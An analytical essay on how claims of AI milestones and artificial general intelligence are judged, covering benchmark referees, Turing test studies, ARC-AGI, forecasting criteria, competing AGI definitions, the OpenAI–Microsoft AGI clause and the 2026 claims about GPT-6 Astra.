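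In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The declaration is more credible because an evaluator gains little by retiring its own best-known test. But the company that owns the model paid for the original benchmark, so a separate score on problems whose solutions the company had never seen would be more informative than the total.

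ARC Prize has a different potential conflict. Its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also started an AI company, Ndea, in 2025, so they have a stake in the field they referee. The foundation also changed how it tests models on ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI's complaint, but it publishes the scores from both harnesses, so readers can see how much the change helped OpenAI.

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Access can come with conditions, and METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. It said this was not true of its other reports. Readers therefore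 know that something may be missing from the GPT-5 report, but they can't tell what.

By May 2026, METR had put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It could confirm that the strongest models had reached the top of its scale, but not how far beyond it they were or which was ahead. To extend the scale, METR needs longer tasks and a record of how long humans take to complete each one, which means paying skilled people to spend several days on a single task.

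## Criteria moved afterwards and criteria fixed in advance

Even after a referee confirms that a machine did what its makers say it did, people may reply that the task never needed intelligence. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of artificial intelligence, that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec).

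Douglas Hofstadter made the same point in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) by quoting "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and called Tesler's theorem. Tesler later corrected the quotation. He had said that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet, which is a claim about how people use the word. Researchers call this tendency the AI effect.

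### What the goalposts complaint assumes

People who build AI systems often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. Written out, the accusation runs:

1. Critics said that a certain task requires intelligence.
2. A machine did the task.
3. The critics then said that the task doesn't require intelligence after all.
4. Therefore their standard was never sincere.

The critics who set a standard are often not the people who later reject it. John Searle in 1980 and Ned Block in 1981 argued that a machine could hold a perfect conversation and understand nothing, when no program came close to holding one. A philosopher who repeats their arguments about today's chatbots may be wrong, but hasn't withdrawn an earlier standard.

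A person can also treat a task as evidence of intelligence without defining intelligence by it. Suppose you think that half of all intelligent systems could learn to beat a chess champion, but only one in a hundred unintelligent systems could. A win then multiplies the odds that the winner is intelligent by 50. If engineers then build a champion that only searches through moves, you learn that your second figure was much too low, and a win is now weak evidence of intelligence. You have changed your mind about chess without changing your idea of intelligence.

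Hofstadter, for example, both set a standard and withdrew it. In 1979 he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In February 1996, after Deep Blue took its first game from Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared the machine's play to flying without flapping one's wings. His reversal was hardly insincere, since he acknowledged that his prediction had failed and explained why.

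The complaint about moved criteria is still partly right, though. Someone who has had to give up chess, then Go, then conversation as a test should be less confident about the next one, however good the reasons were each time.

### Go before and after 2016

Krašovec defends the complaint that critics move the criteria after a machine meets them, using the reception of AlphaGo as his example. Before 2016, he writes, people thought that Go demanded a creative intuition no machine could have. Afterwards the writer James Bridle grouped Go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles", Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri pointed out that its rules are fixed, and Kate Crawford called AlphaGo's play "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec answers Crawford that describing a mechanism doesn't settle whether it is intelligent, since Lee Sedol's neurons also fired in complex patterns during the match and nobody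 concludes from this that Lee wasn't thinking.

That is a good answer to Crawford, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their criteria afterwards. Krašovec takes the earlier opinion of Go from other writers and doesn't show that any of these critics had shared it. Another of his targets, Meredith Broussard, wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because it had no consciousness. No victory at any game would have met that standard, so she can't have changed it in response to one.

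Like Crawford, Krašovec judges machines by how they work, but the two disagree about which methods qualify as intelligent. Krašovec calls early AI programs unintelligent because they applied preset rules, and he counts AlphaGo as intelligent because it makes its own decisions in response to its surroundings.

His explanation for the AI effect is psychological. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as awareness, so they automatically credit awareness to anything that seems intelligent. When they also feel sure that a machine isn't aware, the easiest way to resolve the contradiction is to deny that it is intelligent. He contrasts this with the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1966 chatbot whose users credited it with feelings. In his view, ELIZA was too crude to threaten anyone's beliefs, so users could enjoy the illusion. He bases his explanation on the neuroscientist Michael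 Graziano's theory of awareness, and offers no experiment on people who dismiss AI.

Critics accused of raising the bar can reply that developers lower it, by replacing a demanding standard with an easier one that the machine can meet and announcing success under the original name. The Turing test has attracted both accusations.

### What Turing asked for

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a three-person game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine, sets no time limit, and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The pass mark is therefore how often men posing as women fool the interrogator, and somebody has to run the original game to measure it.

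Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which is the opposite of the AI effect.

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London that used Turing's prediction as its pass mark. A program had to fool more than 30% of the judges in five-minute chats. Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, fooled 10 out of 30. If it had fooled one fewer, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

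Experts including Murray Shanahan immediately disputed the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test (Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). Critics cited in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) complained that the age and Ukrainian nationality of the chatbot's boy persona excused odd answers. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that the organizers mistook a forecast for a criterion.

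When critics objected in 2014, a harder test already existed, and the claimants had lowered the standard. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half of the judges in the three-player game, according to Temtsin and colleagues. No program ever won the medal.

### Passing with a persona

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, reported that language models had passed a three-player test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the interrogator used a split screen to question a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen ran the test with undergraduates and paid online participants. They set the pass mark at 50%, the error rate expected if interrogators were guessing.

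The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with ELIZA and the older GPT-4o for comparison. In some games they told the two stronger models to play the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They later ran 396 more games with a 15-minute limit, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow Turing more closely. They set no time limit and played both versions of the game, 37 times each, with volunteers in separate rooms at a New Zealand university. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also let the model write its own instructions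 for passing as human.

| Study | Player posing as someone else | Time limit | Interrogator wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
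| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 3% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | A man posing as a woman | None | 57% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | None | 44%, and 8% undecided |

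Temtsin and colleagues fooled only one interrogator and conclude that claims of a pass are premature. But they tested a weaker model than GPT-4.5 and told it to answer in formal language, so their result can't refute the result for GPT-4.5, which used slang. GPT-4o also did badly in the San Diego test when it had no persona.

Their game between men and women is more useful, because it measures the benchmark Turing proposed, which almost everyone else skipped. Interrogators were wrong in 57% of those games (95% interval about 41% to 72%), so Jones and Bergen's choice of 50% was reasonable. GPT-4.5's 73% is above Turing's benchmark as measured in New Zealand, and GPT-5's 59% is about level with it, although the results being compared come from different groups of people.

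The time limit may matter too. Interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo took 14 minutes on average to decide, so a five-minute limit probably stops many people before they are ready. The stronger models still passed at 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen had to change the models as well as the time limit, so nobody can say how much of the drop from 73% to 59% came from the longer games.

Segersven and Henttonen registered their pass mark before they collected any data, so they could not move it afterwards. But they chose "no significant difference" from chance, the same weak standard that Microsoft used for its translation claim, and their data are compatible with judges being right about two times in three. Their detailed findings are more convincing than the verdict. In 23 exchanges the judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right in only two.

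### Whether the judges or the test changed

Once machines began to pass, the people who ran these experiments described the test differently. Bergen says it is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen call it a way to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. This looks just like the AI effect, because researchers said the standard measures something else after a machine had met it.

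In this case the reason comes from the results. GPT-4.5 fooled half as many interrogators without its persona, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did as well as GPT-4o. Bergen observes that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew. Segersven and Henttonen's interpretation also predates the machines' success. Sociologists had spent two decades using the same game, with people in every role, to see whether outsiders could pass as members of a group.

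A pass may also reflect the interrogators' skill more than the machine's. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People did better than chance, but when they had to pick the human answer, their sensitivity, a measure on which 0 is guessing, fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation correctly told the two answers apart in 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5, acting as interrogator, had a sensitivity of about 2.

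Results differ in other versions of the game. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in an online game with 1.5 million players, people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognized it 60% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that participants in group discussions told AI from people with 72% accuracy. In the spoken version in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged no system human more than 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers of English and 70% for real speakers of Chinese.

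Several models, when told which character to play, have passed a typed three-player test lasting 5 to 15 minutes. Denying that this meets the standard most people had in mind when they talked about "the Turing test" would be changing the criterion afterwards. But people can accept that the models passed without agreeing that they think, unless they had also accepted Turing's proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can pass such a test.

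### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet's puzzles make a simpler case, because the same person designed the test, commented on the result and then replaced the test. He published the set now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and called the test a work in progress with several known weaknesses.

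In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% with its larger computing budget. ARC Prize had offered its main prize for 85%, but o3 didn't qualify because the rules, published months earlier, limited computing and required open code. Chollet called the score a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that it might score below 30% on a second version of the test, which he said had been in development since 2022.

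ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. The format was the same, but the designers left out puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. They tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average person scored about 60%. OpenAI's publicly released version of o3 scored about 3%.

Chollet had described the first test as unfinished before anyone solved it, gave o3 credit when it did well, and had begun the replacement two years earlier. Someone withdrawing a criterion to avoid conceding would not have done these things. But ARC Prize helped cause the confusion by adding "AGI" to the name of the puzzles in 2024. People could reasonably expect a high score on a test with that name to mean more than its designers later said it did.

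ARC-AGI-2, like Humanity's Last Exam, left out questions that existing programs could handle, so the low scores at its launch prove little. How long scores stay low is more informative. Five years passed before a system got above 85% on the first version. On the second, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% after eleven months, and on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% within six months, at least with OpenAI's preferred harness. Part of the speed-up may be due to increased attention, since few large companies worked on the puzzles before 2024.

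In his comments on o3, Chollet also wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion has no date or pass mark, and it depends on how hard people look for such tasks, but it commits him to conceding that AGI has arrived if they look and find none.

### Four conditions on Metaculus

A stricter way to prevent arguments afterwards is to write down the conditions and let people forecast when a machine will meet them. Thousands of volunteers do this on the website Metaculus. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible years. When the event happens, the site's administrators declare the question resolved, and forecasters who put a lot of probability close to the actual date score well.

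In 2020 Metaculus opened a question on when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system has to meet all four of the question's conditions and be integrated enough that it can, for instance, explain how it solved an exam problem.

| Condition | Difficulty in settling it |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest last took place in 2019, and its games had varied from 5 to 25 minutes |
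| Score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | The best-known sets are public, so a model may have seen the answers |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Developers rarely disclose everything in their training data |
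| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms in under 100 hours of play | A developer has little to gain from running the test |

The required abilities have turned out to be the easier part of the criteria to meet. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 or so that the condition requires. This doesn't settle whether GPT-4 met the condition, because outsiders can't count the SAT papers in its training data. A limit of ten papers may have seemed sensible when the question was new, but developers have since trained models on much of the public internet, and few would exclude the SAT to meet a forecasting site's condition.

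The Loebner condition has a similar problem. Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the human in well over half of their games, which meets the silver medal's threshold. But whether this was a test "of the kind" that would win depends on which year's rules apply, and the organizers are no longer available to decide.

The Metaculus question resolves if somebody demonstrates such a system, or if its developers credibly state that it could meet the conditions. In a dispute, Metaculus can appoint a panel. Writing the conditions down in advance has therefore reduced the need for judgement but not removed it. If the administrators insist on the exact wording, they may date the event years after the abilities arrived. They could instead relax a condition that no longer makes sense and publish their reason, but they would then be changing the criteria afterwards, which is what critics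 get blamed for.

### Gold at the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, made a simpler commitment. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, while Yudkowsky expected sudden leaps. In late 2021 they looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities, and Christiano published the terms in February 2022. They chose whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold within the contestants' time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

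The two men were betting their reputations more than money, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much the result should affect them. If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, an AI winning gold should double a bystander's odds that Yudkowsky was the better guide. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or only about 1.1.

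Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced their gold-level scores in July 2025, the last year that counted. The terms of the bet didn't specify how the AI had to work or who had to own it, so Yudkowsky won, if we accept the companies' accounts of the test conditions.

Christiano had also put a 4% probability on an AI solving the hardest problem of the contest. Because people might argue afterwards about which problem was hardest, he fixed a rule. The hardest would be problem 6, unless that problem was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case it would be problem 3. The rule mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and DeepMind's systems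 could not solve it. In 2025 the hardest under the rule was problem 6, which both companies' models missed.

The rule Christiano had written down two years earlier made his prediction right on a technicality. Without it, AlphaProof's success would have started a dispute about whether he had been wrong. AlphaProof's solution is still better evidence of what machines could do in 2024 than the outcome of the prediction.

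The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of computer scientists and mathematicians announced in 2019, also required a gold medal but added several conditions. The AI had to receive the problems and give its answers in Lean, without using the internet. Its developers had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest, so that anyone could reproduce the result. The models from DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and were not public, so their performance decided the wager but did not meet the challenge.

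Requiring Lean removes the need for human markers, and requiring an open release lets outsiders check for hidden help, which the Olympiad's president said in 2025 that he could not do. But these conditions also make the challenge a poor measure of when the ability arrived, because a company can fail it by keeping its model private. Yudkowsky had noticed the open-source rule during the original discussion and limited his forecast to whether the technical capability would exist.

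### Every task and every occupation

Experts' forecasts also depend on the wording of the criterion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace's team asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not it was adopted, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

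| Criterion | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates given for a 50% chance that machines can do every task and that they can do every occupation are 69 years apart, a gap that is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at the same time or soon after. Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of experts is unlikely to explain the gap.

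The earlier questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The survey can't show which group's answers were closer to what its members believed, or whether they had a settled belief at all.

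Both dates were earlier than in the team's 2022 survey, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Depending on which date they used, a headline writer in either year could cite that year's survey to report that experts expected machines to overtake people within about forty years, or not for about a century.

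## Declaring general intelligence and a singularity

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. That was about two decades before the median date that experts gave Grace's team for machines that can do every task. Grace's team had defined the milestone for the experts, but neither executive gave a definition of AGI, and a system can meet one definition and fail another.

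### What each definition would accept as proof

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

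OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Proof would have to show how well a system does people's jobs, for example that it does the work of accountants, programmers and managers better than they do and with little supervision. The charter doesn't exclude physical work such as plumbing, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that the definition seems to require deployment. A system that could do a job the law reserves for people would never be able to show its economic value in that job.

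Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with levels. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Because the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, a Competent AGI would have to match the median translator at translating and the median programmer at programming, and few people could do both.

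"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging as of September 2023. It considered Competent AGI the closest match to most earlier definitions, and the definition in OpenAI's charter nearer to Virtuoso. The levels can't yet settle a dispute because the paper did not supply the standard set of tasks needed to rate a system.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the work of psychologists who test it in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapts tests for each and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and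 for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the gist of a film later or sticking to a user's corrections over time.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed gains nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new. This objection is a good reason not to read GPT-5's 57% as a little over halfway to AGI, but it doesn't affect the threshold, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI and a system without lasting memory can't reach 100%. The threshold may still be too high. The sample questions include the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these.

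ARC Prize defines AGI by learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

| Definition | Humans compared | What would count as proof | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People doing paid work | Better work than theirs in most of the economy | High scores on tests unrelated to jobs |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | The median skilled adult at each task | Matching them on most cognitive tasks | Excellence at a few tasks |
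| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Full marks for all ten abilities | Brilliant mathematics without lasting memory |
| ARC Prize | Anyone learning a new skill | Learning any human skill from as little experience | Skill that took far more practice than a person needs |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions like those of Hendrycks's team, Morris's team and ARC Prize did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems replace workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but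 does not measure it. Aguilera Briones also wants anyone who proposes a threshold to state who may certify and revise it, and what they stand to gain. OpenAI and Microsoft once had to settle some of these questions in a contract.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from that announcement. OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. The board could therefore have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from the company's best technology by declaring AGI. The only published test for AGI was the one-sentence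 definition in OpenAI's charter.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could plausibly pay those investors in full. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a narrow product could earn $100 billion and a general system that OpenAI gave away could earn nothing. The test was also based on profits the systems could generate rather than profits already earned, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

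In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). As TechRadar pointed out, OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. The verdict also mattered much less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included systems built after AGI. But verification would still end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement, and if it came before 2030, it would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods early. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want an early verdict, and Microsoft had a reason to want a late one. The announcement did not name the experts or give the definition of AGI they would use.

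On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both took this phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone.

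OpenAI never made a declaration under the clause, so nobody found out how a panel would have decided. When Brockman spoke of AGI that September, his words no longer had any effect on the contract. These accounts don't show that OpenAI waited for this reason, but the change meant that claiming AGI had far fewer consequences.

### Musk's request to a court

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival company, sued OpenAI in a California court. Among other things, he asked the court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. His complaint relied on what he called the founding agreement, under which, according to Built In's *Why Elon Musk Lost His Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, OpenAI was to develop AGI "for the benefit of humanity".

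Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024, before a ruling, and brought another in federal court two months later. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject his claims as filed too late, according to Fortune (2026). The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that such a verdict does not decide whether the complaint was right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the judge had made clear she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, and that Musk said he would appeal.

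No court has therefore decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk would have struggled to prove that it was under either of the detailed definitions, since Morris and colleagues placed models of that generation at the lowest level of AGI and Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27%. A judge would first have had to choose between such definitions without a statute specifying which one applied.

### "The AGI era"

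At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he had said that people have their own definitions of AGI, which make it "almost this blurry thing". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

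As evidence, Brockman cited Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which it reached only with OpenAI's preferred harness, and its ability to operate a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. Earlier systems needed a special connection to each program, and many programs don't offer one. The ability to operate a computer this way is relevant to the charter's definition because a system that can use any software could in principle do a large share of office work.

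OpenAI's own figures show that Astra was still far from doing that work reliably. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can complete business tasks involving several steps and programs. Live Science also reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. None of these tests is a fair sample of all paid work, so they can't prove that Astra falls short of the charter, but they don't support the claim that it outperforms people at most jobs.

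ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the best score, called Astra's results a "step-function change" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games can test only a few such skills.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A company can have a separate system for each human ability without having a general one. OpenAI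 announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the launch, but an unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and check it.

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chollet's criterion for AGI also depends on whether people can still find such tasks. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said she did not believe that Astra was AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. But the lack of a definition supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

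Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

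Completing Marcus's ten tasks would be evidence of AGI, but failing them shows much less, since almost no human could do eight of them. Marcus also co-wrote, with Hendrycks and 31 others, a definition of AGI that requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The two standards are compatible if completing the ten tasks is enough to prove AGI but not necessary for it. In that case, Astra's failure doesn't refute Huang's claim. A stronger objection is that Huang gave no evidence of his own beyond Astra's release.

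OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about the value of the term AGI. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

### The argument in *Nature*

A more careful case had appeared seven months earlier, in a February 2026 *Nature* comment by a philosopher, a computer scientist and a linguist at UC San Diego and a philosopher at the University of Virginia. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

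They start from the way we judge people. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head or relies on one decisive test before accepting that the colleague is intelligent. We rely on what the person can do, and our confidence grows as the tasks get harder. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers of evidence they propose for machines:

- At the Turing-test tier, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
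- At the expert tier, it wins gold at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and shows competent creative and practical reasoning.
- At the superhuman tier, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models already meet the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few humans meet it and we still regard the rest as generally intelligent. They also don't require several qualities of human thinking that they consider inessential. A requirement that a machine never make a silly mistake, or that it beat every specialist, would also disqualify every person.

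*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, argues that the piece it answers slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and that the bigger problem is the question itself. The slip matters because the second term has other definitions, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A reader could accept that ChatGPT has some general intelligence and still deny that it meets that definition.

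Other critics reject the comparison with people because we can judge humans and language models by more than their outputs. Engineers built the models and know that training adjusts them to predict the next piece of text. Krašovec replied to a similar point about AlphaGo that describing a mechanism doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. But the mechanism does affect how much a good answer proves. The vast amount of human writing used to train a model may include many similar answers, so the model's olympiad medals are weaker evidence of practical reasoning than a person's would be.

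GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is the hardest evidence for Chen and colleagues to explain. Their tiers mainly concern what a system can do with the problem in front of it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also test what it retains afterwards. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

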